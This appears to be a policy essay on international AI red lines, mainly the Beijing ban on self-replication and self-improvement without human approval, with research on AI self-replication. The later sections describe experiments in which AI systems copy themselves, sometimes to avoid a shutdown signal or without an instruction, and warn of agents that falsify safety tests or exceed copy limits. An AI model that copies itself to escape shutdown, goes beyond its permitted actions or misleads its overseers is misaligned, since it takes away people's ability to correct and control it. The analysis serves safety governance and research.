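The first International Dialogue on AI Safety took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Its conveners were Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the Asilomar principles with reservations; Stuart Russell, who had spoken at the Asilomar conference; Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University; and Ya-Qin Zhang, also of Tsinghua and a former president of Baidu. Bengio and Yao had won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. The partners were Russell's research centre at Berkeley, the non-profit FAR AI and the Ditchley Foundation. The Center for Human-Compatible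 AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) lists 19 signatories to the resulting statement, including Yi Zeng and Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute.

The signatories saw "a serious risk that future AI systems may escape human control altogether" and believed that AI might threaten humanity's existence in the coming decades. They wanted governments to monitor large data centres and require registration of models above a certain capability threshold, including open-source copies and derivatives. They also wanted independent auditors to evaluate the most advanced models. They said developers should spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and governments should fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion.

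The statement also recommends "clear red lines". If a system crosses one, its operators should immediately shut it down along with all its copies, and governments should cooperate to keep this possible. Before deploying a system, and during training for the most advanced ones, developers should demonstrate to regulators that it won't cross the lines. Russell said that developers who can't demonstrate this "cannot build or deploy their systems".

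The signatories didn't specify what the red lines are, and the Ditchley statement mentions neither self-improvement nor self-replication. It covers who has a duty and who checks in much more detail than principle 22, but the Asilomar participants named the acts that worried them. A regulator couldn't use the statement to stop a developer from building a self-improving system without first deciding that self-improvement was a red line.

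The demand to shut down "all copies" depends on something like a rule against self-replication, because an operator can shut down every copy only if it knows where they are. If a system had copied itself to unmonitored computers, the operator could comply in good faith and still leave copies running. The signatories didn't draw this conclusion in the statement, but it is a practical reason to treat copying as a separate red line.

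The Chinese version of the statement differs slightly from the English, in which developers "should" demonstrate safety "to regulators' satisfaction". In the Chinese, they must prove it to obtain the regulators' approval. The English could describe an inspection that a developer has to pass, but the Chinese more clearly describes a permit. Under either wording, a system that keeps changing itself raises the problem Schneider pointed out in 2017, that a safety check covers only the version of the system that was checked. Requiring proof during training as well as before deployment helps, but the signatories didn't specify how often a developer would have to provide new proof.

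### The Bletchley Declaration

The organisers released the Ditchley statement on 31 October 2023, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. On 1 November, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. They acknowledged that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, whether deliberate or accidental, and that one source of risk was "unintended issues of control". They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies in response, which could differ by country.

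The declaration has no red lines and no self-improvement clause. Its signatories promised less than the scientists at Ditchley, even though they had more power. Six months later, 25 leading AI scientists judged progress since the summit insufficient, according to the University of Oxford (2024). One of them, the Oxford engineer Philip Torr, wanted governments to move from "vague proposals" to concrete commitments. By then, IDAIS had held its second meeting, in Beijing, where participants named the red lines that the Ditchley statement had not specified.

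## March 2024: The Beijing statement and the requirement of human approval

The International Dialogues on AI Safety held their second meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. The participants agreed on red lines, including one that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless a human approves and helps. This rule is stricter than Asilomar principle 22 in most respects, and it came with a plan for enforcement. But the statement had no legal force, and none of its 24 signatories came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

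### The five red lines

The Safe AI Forum, then a project of FAR AI, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) hosted the meeting. According to the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the participants spent the first day discussing safety research and possible regulation, and finished by agreeing on the statement. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes" and proposed red lines as a way for countries to coordinate, as countries had during the Cold War to avoid nuclear disaster.

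The self-improvement clause comes first, under the heading "Autonomous Replication or Improvement". Under it, AI systems should not "be able to copy or improve" themselves without "explicit human approval and assistance". The clause covers both exact copies and "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities".

Under the other red lines, AI systems should not act to increase their own power unduly, substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, or be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own. They also should not be able to consistently mislead their designers or regulators about how likely or able they are to cross any other red line. This rule on deception supports the one on copying, because a developer has to test whether a system can copy itself, and a system that hid the ability would pass.

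The signatories called the list non-exhaustive and promised to add to it at later meetings.

### How it differs from the Asilomar principle

| Question | Asilomar principle 22 (2017) | Beijing red line (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Which act does it cover? | Self-improvement and self-replication that could lead to rapid growth | Any copying or improvement, including building a new system of similar or greater ability |
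| Conduct or ability? | What developers designed the system to do | What the system is able to do without human approval and help |
| Who carries the duty? | Unspecified | Unspecified in the clause; developers and governments in the enforcement plan |
| What makes the act permissible? | "Strict safety and control measures" | Explicit human approval and assistance |
| Who checks? | Unspecified | National regulators, under rules that an international audit would assess |

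Principle 22 lets developers build a self-improving system if they apply strict safeguards. The Beijing clause prohibits a system from improving itself without explicit human approval. If nobody has made a decision about a system, principle 22 therefore allows the work to continue under those safeguards, while the Beijing clause does not allow the system to improve itself. The word "explicit" also prevents a developer from treating silence as consent.

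The Beijing clause is weaker in one respect, though, because it doesn't require the improvement to be safe. An engineer could satisfy it by approving a reckless experiment and helping to run it, whereas principle 22 would still require strict safety measures if the experiment could lead to rapid growth. The signatories dealt with safety elsewhere in the statement by asking developers to prove that their systems won't cross the red lines, but a system that improves itself with human approval and assistance doesn't cross this one.

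By replacing "designed to" with "able to", the Beijing statement also covers abilities that nobody planned, which principle 22 left out, so it applies regardless of what the developer intended.

"Able to" could refer to an AI system's skill or to its situation. A system might have the skill to copy itself but be unable to use it because the developer's security prevents it. Developers must not build such a system if the clause is about skill, but they may build and contain it if the clause is about the system's situation. The organisers' announcement supports the stricter reading, since it describes the scientists as in favour of "prohibiting the development of AI systems that can autonomously replicate, improve" and so on. The clause's exception for human approval fits the looser reading better, because approval can't change whether a system has a skill, only whether it gets to use it.

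The drafters seem to have noticed the difference between ability and conduct. The clause on power seeking covers the actions a system takes, while those on copying, cyberattacks and deception cover what it is "able" to do.

Principle 22 left the safety measures open, but the Beijing clause specifies two conditions, approval and assistance. The clause joins them with "and", so approval alone isn't enough. If a person approved a fully automated process and then left it to run, the process would have approval but arguably no assistance. The clause is therefore demanding for any company that wants to automate its research completely. Ministers at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 used a similar phrase about autonomous replication, "without explicit human approval or permission", as *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* notes. They did not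 mention assistance, and they were describing a risk rather than setting a prohibition.

The clause doesn't specify who has to approve, how much they need to understand or how often they must decide. Taken literally, it allows approval by any human, including a thief who stole a model and told it to spread. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) cites the clause and observes that the criteria for meaningful approval "remain unclear". *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that developers should follow the clause until there is a strong safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe). The Beijing statement didn't include any such expiry condition.

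Finally, the Beijing clause has no condition about rapid growth, so a single copy is enough to violate it. Regulators don't have to forecast how fast a system would grow, as they would under principle 22, and sceptics like Thorstad can't exempt a system by arguing that its growth would be slow. But the rule is also much broader. Read literally, it covers even a program that tunes its own settings, unless starting the program counts as approval and assistance.

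The sentence about new systems matters because an AI system could leave itself unchanged and train a better replacement. Good's argument was about machines designing their successors, and unlike principle 22, the Beijing clause covers this case explicitly. It doesn't obviously cover a system that builds a weaker version of itself, small enough to run on ordinary computers. The weaker version would not be an exact copy, and whether its abilities were "similar" would be a matter of judgement.

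### The Chinese version

The English title mentions red lines, but the Chinese title, 北京AI安全国际共识, does not. It means "Beijing AI Safety International Consensus", according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI. A Chinese reader who saw only the title would expect a general agreement on safety rather than a list of prohibitions.

The opening passage about the Cold War also differs a little. The English version says that scientific and governmental "coordination" helped to prevent a thermonuclear catastrophe, while the Chinese version, quoted on FAR AI's page *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, uses 合作, "cooperation". "Cooperation" suggests working together, whereas rivals can coordinate just by staying out of each other's way, but one word in a preamble doesn't support much of a conclusion.

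Chinese coverage could give the statement a different emphasis. In July 2025, when IDAIS met in Shanghai, Huanqiu's *“AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家* (2025) described the Beijing statement as a call for the industry to put a 紧箍咒 on AI research and applications. In the novel *Journey to the West*, this is the spell a monk recites to tighten a band around the Monkey King's head whenever he misbehaves. Huanqiu gives the purpose as keeping people from misusing the technology, whereas the clause on copying and improvement is mainly about the danger of a system acting without anyone's permission.

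### The enforcement plan

The signatories wanted governments to immediately start registering AI models and training runs above "certain compute or capability thresholds", which the statement doesn't set. Registration would show governments the most advanced systems in their countries and give them ways to stop people from distributing or running dangerous ones.

The kind of threshold a government chooses matters a lot for self-improvement, because a system like the Darwin Gödel Machine can improve without a large new training run. A threshold based on computing power could therefore miss it, while one based on capability would catch it only if somebody tested for the relevant ability.

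On 16 March, five days after the meeting, a group of Chinese legal scholars published a draft AI law that would require the registration of "critical AI systems", according to AI Safety in China. The draft exempted free, open-source models, whereas the Ditchley signatories had wanted registration to cover open-source copies.

Countries would then adopt compatible rules to keep systems from crossing the red lines. An international audit would examine each country's regulations, rather than each company's models, and a country whose regulations fell short would lose access to global markets. The statement doesn't specify who would conduct the audit or which products the country could no longer sell. The signatories also called for new multilateral institutions with enforcement powers, and presumably one of these would conduct the audit.

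The signatories expected that the threat of losing market access would effectively prevent the development and deployment of systems that breach the red lines, which seems too optimistic. Losing a market hurts a company most when it has something to sell there. A self-improving system could be worth more to its developer doing research inside the company than as a product, and most of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected developers to keep such systems for internal use. The threat could still work indirectly, because a government that stood to lose exports for its whole AI industry would have a reason to inspect its companies' private work. But this would require the large markets to agree to impose the threat, including on each other.

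IDAIS says the "onus should be on developers" to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the red lines, and lists three ways to do so: rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees and mathematical proofs. This reverses the usual position, in which a regulator has to show that a product is dangerous before banning it. The three methods differ greatly in what they can establish. Testing can reveal that a system is able to copy itself but can't rule it out, because a system that fails in a hundred tests may succeed in the next one with a better prompt or better tools. A mathematical proof could rule it out within the proof's assumptions, but Schneider's doubt about verifying self-modifying programs applies here too.

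The signatories wanted methods for testing the red lines to be ready "prior to there being a meaningful risk of them being crossed". They recommended automating more of the testing, with human oversight, so that it could keep up with AI development.

Lastly, they called on AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. The Ditchley statement had made a similar demand. Some signatories asked for less when speaking for themselves. AI Safety in China reports that in March 2024 Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of BAAI, supported a minimum of 10% or 15%, although he also said that makers of nuclear power equipment spend 95% of their research budgets on safety. Ya-Qin Zhang, one of the conveners, had also proposed a lower figure than the statements he signed.

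### Who signed

IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 24 signatories, the same number AI Safety in China gives. FAR AI's page marks a 25th person, Conor McGurk of the Safe AI Forum, as a Beijing signatory. AI Safety in China also mentions British government officials among the signatories, but neither IDAIS nor FAR AI lists any.

Eleven of the 24 signatories had signed the Ditchley statement, including all four of its conveners. The best-known newcomer was Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, who had also won the Turing Award. Another was Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs. More than half of all the signatories, 13 of the 24, were based in China or had made their careers there.

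Four signatories held senior positions at Chinese companies: Zhang Peng, chief executive of the AI developer Zhipu AI; Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok; Tian Tian, chief executive of RealAI; and Tian Suning, chairman of AsiaInfo. AI Safety in China considered Zhang Peng's and Li Hang's signatures notable because neither had previously expressed major concerns about the risks of the most advanced AI. It also pointed out that the statement had no binding requirements, so the signatures did not commit Zhipu or ByteDance to any particular safety measure.

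Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind signed. In 2017, by contrast, Hassabis and Musk endorsed the Asilomar principles, whose self-improvement clause was looser than Beijing's, and several leaders of American companies attended the conference. The organisers of the Beijing statement chose whom to invite, so the missing signatures don't show that anyone refused to sign or found the clause too strict. According to FAR AI, the Safe AI Forum also takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, which makes it more independent of the companies but may also weaken its ties to them.

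The signatures show that a good number of leading scientists in China and the West were willing to endorse a ban on AI systems improving themselves without human approval and help. Whatever the reason for the absences, the statement is not evidence that the companies closest to building such systems agreed.

### The meeting with Chinese officials

On the second day, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI. The organisers reported that "officials expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement". The Financial Times article *Chinese and western scientists identify ‘red lines’ on AI risks* said the officials' participation signalled "tacit official endorsement" of the forum and its results.

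That may be reading too much into their presence. Their enthusiasm was reported by the organisers, who had good reason to want it, and the announcement doesn't name the officials or mention any promise they made. Governments often send people to listen to proposals they don't intend to adopt. But the officials could easily have stayed away from a meeting on human extinction and international limits on AI, and a foreign-organised event in Beijing that senior officials attended must have had at least some approval.

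An early opportunity for a clearer signal came two weeks later, on 24 March. Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister of science and technology who had represented China at Bletchley Park, spoke about AI governance at the China Development Forum, where officials meet foreign business leaders and experts. Wu acknowledged that AI might threaten humanity's common interests but, according to AI Safety in China, only repeated China's existing positions.

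Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University dean with influence in Chinese policy circles, signed the Beijing statement. In interviews and speeches that month, Xue argued for international "bottom lines" on AI safety, comparing them to the global rules for civil aviation. Xue reasoned that because every country has an interest in not losing control of AI, countries could agree on the worst risks and regulate everyday uses separately. AI Safety in China took this as a hint that Chinese diplomats might be open to the idea, but it is weak evidence because Xue was speaking as an academic.

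Bengio told the Financial Times that governments around the world "should impose" the red lines on the development and deployment of AI.

### A signatory's criticism

Yi Zeng, who had led the drafting of the 2019 Beijing AI Principles, signed the Beijing statement and then criticised it. Zeng, Guan and colleagues wrote in *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks* that the five red lines seemed to have come about in a "somewhat ad hoc manner", without a theory to explain and justify them. They accepted that the statement was only a first step.

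They suggested working backwards from how an AI catastrophe would unfold. Something triggers a failure in an AI system, the system begins to do harm, and the harm spreads until it threatens human existence. A good set of red lines should remove likely triggers, make sure people can respond quickly to a failure, and slow the spread of harm. From this they derived four rules. AI must not get around effective human oversight, help anyone carry out harmful mass actions without consent, change the operating rules of infrastructure without authorisation, or independently research technologies that don't benefit humanity.

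Zeng and colleagues place the Beijing clause on copying and improvement under the last of these rules. They argue that it would restrict research that advances AI without a matching benefit for people, and they want human authorities to oversee such research at every stage.

Zeng and colleagues give a reason for each rule, which makes it easier to see what is missing. But for self-improvement, the result seems worse than the original. It's fairly easy to establish whether a system has made a running copy of itself, but much harder to decide whether a technology benefits humanity. They recognise this when they call for a clearer definition, and any developer would argue that its next model does benefit humanity. Copying also isn't really research. Elsewhere they deal with self-replication under the infrastructure rule, which would limit how far a system could expand, so even in their own framework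 it's not obvious where the Beijing clause belongs.

### Enforcing the red lines: the Venice statement

IDAIS met again in September 2024, in Venice. According to the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, the meeting focused on how to enforce the Beijing red lines. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* described the outcome as the most substantive consensus so far, though Noema belongs to the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the meeting.

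IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) would have developers demonstrate to "domestic authorities" that their systems won't cross "red lines such as those defined in the IDAIS-Beijing consensus statement". The Beijing signatories had put the burden of proof on developers without specifying whom they had to convince. But the 2024 Venice statement has no new self-improvement clause, and the words "such as" leave a country free to choose other red lines. The Venice signatories added that scientists still needed to reach more agreement on red lines.

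The signatories' main addition was early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model might be close to crossing a red line. A model below these thresholds would need only limited testing. Suppose a model could rent a server and install software on it but couldn't yet get hold of its own weights. It couldn't copy itself, but a regulator might reasonably set the threshold there. This addresses a practical problem in the Beijing statement, under which a developer could discover that its system had crossed a red line only afterwards.

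Above the threshold, test results would no longer be enough, because they give only a "coarse-grained understanding of a model". The developer would have to submit a safety case, which the signatories defined as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the system's design is safe. They also wanted the safety case to cover the developer's organisation, including its incentives and who is accountable for what. Independent auditors would have enough access to staff, systems and records to check the developer's claims.

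Governments could also require independent experts to approve the safety case "prior to further training or deployment". This would partly fix the weakness in the Beijing clause, under which any human's approval might count, because the approval would come from outsiders who had seen an argument for the system's safety. A system that improves itself inside a company could become dangerous long before anyone deploys it, so a check before further training is more useful than one before release. But the signatories wrote that states "could" require this, and the statement's summary of the proposal mentions only a safety case before deployment.

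For systems already in use, they recommended continuous monitoring and automatic checks that would shut down a model if the assumptions behind its safety case no longer held. They also wanted an international body to bring national safety authorities together and set minimum standards, and they again suggested making market access depend on compliance. Their funding request was less specific than in Beijing, where they had asked for a third of research budgets. They now called for international safety funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development.

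Anthropic's Sam Bowman and Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, signed in Venice, but Zhang Peng and Li Hang did not. Bowman's signature meant that at least one researcher at a leading Western developer had endorsed a text built around the Beijing red lines, although it didn't commit Anthropic to them. Ong Chen Hui, an official at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, also signed.

The Venice signatories also proposed research into verification methods, so that countries wouldn't have to take each other's claims on trust. Examples included independent audits, software that records what a developer has done, and mechanisms built into AI chips. These might eventually let one state confirm that another had declared its large training runs. It would be harder to detect a system rewriting its own software on computers its developer already used for other work, and the statement doesn't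 explain how a foreign inspector would recognise one.

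## What the Beijing wording forbids, and whether AI systems have crossed it

The Beijing clause clearly allows an engineer to use a model as a tool. It is harder to apply when AI systems do most of the work, because compliance then depends on whether "able to" means skill or opportunity, and on how much a person must do before it counts as "approval and assistance". In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that AI systems had already crossed the line by copying themselves. But the researchers had told the systems to do it, so the copying would break the clause if it limits what AI systems can do, but not if it only limits what they do without permission.

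### Three versions of the clause

Even specialists change the clause when they restate it. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* says in its abstract that no AI system should be "able to" improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, but its introduction replaces "able to" with "allowed to". The rules differ because a system may well be able to do something its developer doesn't allow. Several of the paper's authors work for the Safe AI Forum, which co-hosted the Beijing meeting, so unfamiliarity with the text can't explain the change. Field and colleagues put the clause in quotation marks but leave out "able to" and "and assistance", so their version requires only explicit human approval.

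That gives three possible rules, which lead to different results in four cases:

| Case | No system may have the skill to do it alone | A system needs approval and assistance | A system needs approval only |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer uses a model to tune its successor's training | Allows it, unless the model could do it alone | Allows it | Allows it |
| A model writes 90% of its successor's code and people review it | Allows it, unless the model could do the whole job alone | Allows it if review counts as assistance | Allows it |
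| Agents run the whole training cycle after one person clicks "approve" | Forbids it | Forbids it | Allows it |
| A system copies itself to another machine when told to | Forbids it | Probably forbids it | Allows it |

### The four cases

Suppose an engineer asks a model to suggest training settings for its successor, tries them out and keeps the best. The engineer makes an explicit request, approves the result by adopting it, and provides plenty of assistance. The only difficulty is the phrase "able to". If the model could have done the tuning alone, the strictest version forbids the model itself, even though nobody used it that way. It's also hard to say where this ability begins. One researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed pointed out that even "a compiler optimization", a routine technique for making programs run faster, involves some intelligence.

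The second case is close to current practice at Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the code. Reviewers explicitly approve each change when they accept it. They also help build the successor if they find mistakes and rewrite parts of the code, but not if they only press "accept". The 10% that people write is certainly assistance, but the percentage doesn't show how important that code is. It could be the formatting or the part that determines what the successor learns.

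Approving every change is also different from approving the successor, because a thousand changes can each look harmless and still add up to a model that nobody decided to build. If "explicit" is to mean much here, someone has to approve the finished system, or at least the plan for it. The words "able to" raise a separate question about capability. A model that writes 90% of the code under review hasn't shown that it could do the work without the reviewers, and the developer would have to remove them in a test to find out.

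The third case is more plausible than it sounds. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) reports an OpenAI employee's statement that the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running experiments under human direction. Suppose that direction shrinks to a single click that explicitly approves one training cycle. If the new model then starts another cycle itself, either nobody has approved the next successor, or the original click covered every later successor, including ones that nobody could have described at the time.

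The words "and assistance" rule out the third case even if one click can approve the whole cycle, because nobody helps once the cycle has started. "Assistance" makes more sense as help with the work itself. A developer might argue that supplying computers and electricity also counts, but every AI system gets those, so the word would then exclude nothing.

The fourth case has the same structure. The instruction is explicit approval, nobody helps, and the system's success shows that it can copy itself. The case is awkward because an engineer could put the same files on the same machine and start the same program without breaking any version of the rule. The two-condition version would forbid the system from doing this only because no person helped.

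### What would make approval meaningful

*Bare Minimum Mitigations* came out of a two-day workshop with 20 people from universities, industry, civil society and policymaking. It found the criteria for meaningful approval unclear but didn't define approval. It proposed four safeguards, tied to two thresholds, without which a person's approval would mean little.

A developer reaches the first threshold when losing its AI agents would hurt its software research more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers. This measures how much the developer depends on the agents, which is more useful than counting lines of code. By then, the developer should thoroughly understand how its systems are trained and tested, and shouldn't rely on AI to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust it. The paper warns that agents with goals of their own could falsify safety experiments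 or plant bugs. Someone who reads only the agents' account of their work might then approve something quite different from what the agents had built.

The developer should also be able to detect agents that misuse computing power, for example by starting an unauthorised training run. A rule requiring approval depends on this, because unapproved improvements would otherwise go unnoticed.

At the second threshold, AI agents could rapidly improve themselves or other systems until the improved systems could cause a catastrophe, such as killing tens of millions of people. The improvement would take no more than about a year and need no more help than a handful of people with general technical skills could give. The definition also requires "little compute", but this means anything under 100 times what leading developers use for training. Before AI reaches this threshold, developers should be ready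 to tell their home governments quickly about potentially catastrophic risks, and should secure their software against thieves, insiders and the AI systems themselves.

The paper describes the thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action", and they are not binding. A company could also follow all four recommendations and still approve a dangerous successor, since none of them specifies when it should refuse approval.

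Even a well-informed approver can end up approving changes without properly reviewing them. Someone deciding on 200 changes in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. Companies would also have a reason to keep the human role small. A professor whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected that once AI could run complete research cycles, "the human will become the bottleneck" and companies would do everything they could to remove people. A company could easily comply with the rule by keeping one person to click "approve", which might hardly slow an intelligence explosion.

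Campaigners for red lines defend a rule on self-improvement as a way to catch the precursors of superintelligence before anyone builds it. That is a good reason to have such a rule early, but it doesn't answer the objection that people could approve those precursors without examining them. The Beijing wording probably offers a better answer, because it requires human assistance as well as approval. A person who has to assist must do some of the work, and it is hard to do that for thousands of changes without looking at them. This requirement would also slow research, which is why a company in a race would resist it.

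Approvers may also have no way to judge what will happen if they say yes. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) argues that there are no clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes of recursive self-improvement. Conitzer also uses game theory to analyse how one party should decide whether to start the process when another party is making the same choice. The Beijing clause treats approval as a decision about one system, but an approver who expects a rival to go ahead anyway may approve something they would otherwise have refused.

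### What AI researchers think of red lines

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each and found them split over red lines. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, three came from elsewhere in industry and two came from non-profits. The interviewers found seven of the 25 through published papers, eight through conference workshops and ten through personal contacts and recommendations from other participants.

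The interviewers defined a red line as a limit that, if crossed, should trigger a big response from developers or governments. The Beijing wording is stricter because it describes things that must not happen, so a participant could support red lines in the interview and still reject the Beijing clause. The evidence for the split is also fairly weak, because Claude sorted the participants' positions from anonymised transcripts, one at a time, and the researchers left out anyone without a clear view.

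Even supporters saw problems, including the difficulty of specifying a red line. A forecasting researcher argued that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the intelligence explosion people worry about. A score on a particular test is easy to check but may mean little, while "autonomous self-improvement" describes the worry but is hard to measure. The Beijing wording on improvement is similarly hard to measure. Its wording on copying is more concrete, which may be why researchers have tested copying much more directly.

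Enforcement was another concern. A researcher at a leading company thought checking compliance would be "a nightmare", and some participants said it would take authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. Participants also worried that a red line could come too early and hold back useful work, or come too late to be useful. One former company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Their appeal is that a crude rule is harder to argue with than an official's judgement.

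Only five participants clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds. The most common suggestions for transparency included mandatory reports on how far companies had automated their research, and more visibility into the systems that companies use internally. The reports would be useful even with red lines, because nobody could enforce the Beijing clause without knowing what companies do internally.

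### Separating routine development from self-improvement

In August 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American non-profit, started a project on how to oversee systems that improve themselves. The institute's *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) puts the initial grant at $875,000 and names the Future of Life Institute as its partner. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the first part of a series from the project, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations need stronger safeguards. "Configurations" is a useful word because the same model could be a coding assistant at one company and run the training at another.

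Under the definition in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, a system must be able to improve its own design, training or code enough to become meaningfully more capable, and must then use the improved version to make further improvements. This does not cover an engineer who tunes a successor's training with a model's help, or a system that copies itself, since the copy is no more capable. A one-click training cycle would count if the new model goes on to run the next cycle. A model that writes 90% of the code is a borderline case because people are still involved between rounds.

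This is much narrower than the Beijing clause and would spare developers most of the absurd results, but it is no easier to enforce. IST expects recursive self-improvement to come from many gains in models, tools and the software that connects agents, rather than from one breakthrough. If so, there may be no particular day when a company crosses the line. IST acknowledges that there are no agreed signals for when to monitor a system more closely or pause its development, and the project is meant to find some.

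A Chinese commentary avoids the single line altogether. Huxiu's *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026) proposes five levels, with stricter rules at each:

| What the AI system does | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Ordinary research assistance | No extra limits |
| Automatic optimisation towards a fixed goal | Isolated operation, with logs |
| Proposes hypotheses and changes its own structure | Limits on resources and permissions; compulsory outside testing |
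| Carries out most of the research and development | Special licence and continuous auditing |
| Full recursive self-improvement | No unsupervised development; the strictest security and joint international assessment for all experiments |

The engineer's tuning would fall under one of the two lowest levels, and the model that writes 90% of the code probably under the fourth. Huxiu also proposes that people approve every major change before deployment, and that no single system control all the steps of the loop. The second proposal makes the vague word "assistance" more specific. If one system proposes a change, another party has to evaluate it, so a single click can't set off the whole process. This safeguard would help less if the evaluator were another AI system with the same faults.

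### The Fudan experiments

Improvement is hard to measure, but copying is fairly easy to test, because testers only have to check whether a second system is running at the end. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai et al., December 2024) describes tests of two systems built from freely downloadable models, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model.) The researchers added software that let the models plan and run commands, told each system to replicate itself on the local device, and did not intervene. In ten trials each, the Llama system succeeded five times and the Qwen system nine times, and neither ever refused.

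Ten trials are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, since five successes are compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%. But a single success would be enough to show that a system can copy itself.

OpenAI and Google had rated the risk of self-replication in their own models as low, but their tests differed from the Fudan experiment. The Fudan systems had access to their own weights, whereas a commercial model's weights sit on its developer's servers, and a copy that still depended on those servers would stop when the developer turned them off. Pan and colleagues chose downloadable models for this reason. The experiment shows that systems can set up a copy of themselves when they have the files, but not that they can steal the files.

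They also set up two more threatening situations. In one, they added code instructing the system to replicate when it received a shutdown signal. In the other, they told it to make a copy of itself and pass on the instruction to replicate. Some runs succeeded in both, but a person had written the order each time. The second situation does show that one approval can cover more than one generation of copies. The researchers' single instruction produced two, and someone could write an instruction that sets no limit.

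Their conclusions go well beyond the results. They warn that AI systems could "form an AI species" and collude against people, but none of the trials tested for either. They also credit the systems with enough "self-perception" to replicate, but in one failed trial a system shut down its own model by mistake. And they cite the Asilomar principles as a warning that copying and self-improvement would be enough for AI to outsmart people, but that claim isn't in principle 22.

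In March 2025, the same group tested 32 systems on a harder task in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. Each system had to copy itself into a separate virtual machine on the same server. The researchers supplied the login details but deliberately left out some of the software the system needed. Larger models had two hours and smaller ones had 40 minutes. Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once in ten trials, and the best succeeded in seven. One of the eleven had only 14 billion parameters, few enough to run on a personal computer. Models that scored higher on a general test of ability generally did better, with a correlation of about 0.69 between score and success.

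In these trials, too, the researchers told the systems to copy themselves, except in a staged scenario. There, a system working on an unrelated task came across signs that people intended to shut it down, and the researchers report cases in which it copied itself without an explicit instruction. These cases are the closest in either study to a breach of all three versions of the Beijing clause, since nobody had approved the copying or helped with it. But the researchers designed the scenario to see whether a system would do this, so the result is weak evidence of how often it would happen in ordinary use.

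### RepliBench and other measurements

RepliBench, a benchmark from the British government's AI Security Institute, has separate tasks for obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, setting up a copy and keeping the copy running. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The report dates from 18 December 2025 (UK government, *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*, 2025), so these models are now more than a year old.

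In RepliBench, the models were best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to set up a copy and keep it running. The systems in the Fudan trials did manage to set up copies. The results probably differ because the Fudan researchers supplied the machine and only needed the copy to respond at the end of the trial, while RepliBench also covers maintaining access to a machine over time.

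The AI Security Institute judged in 2025 that models were unlikely to succeed at self-replication in real conditions, when they would have to complete several stages in a row without being noticed. For example, a system with an independent 60% chance at each of four stages would complete all four only about 13% of the time. Raising each chance to 90% would bring the total to about 66%. The institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a model could replicate in reality, or that it would try to do so spontaneously.

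*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) comes closer to how copying might happen at work. In one test, 21 models had to balance the load on a computer service as conditions changed, and copying themselves was a means of doing so. The smallest Llama and Qwen models made no copies. The Llama model with 405 billion parameters replicated in 80% of trials and exceeded the three-copy limit in 40%, while the Qwen model with 72 billion did both every time. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* gives the same replication rates for the small and large Qwen models, 0% and 100%, and 40% for one in between. The two reports use the same labels for their measures and may draw on the same experiment, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

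This test shows why the Beijing clause requires "explicit" approval. Someone who asks a system to keep a service running has arguably approved a few extra copies, but only by implication, and hardly an unlimited number. Making too many copies in this way seems a likelier breach of the clause than a dramatic escape, because it doesn't require anyone involved to want anything unusual.
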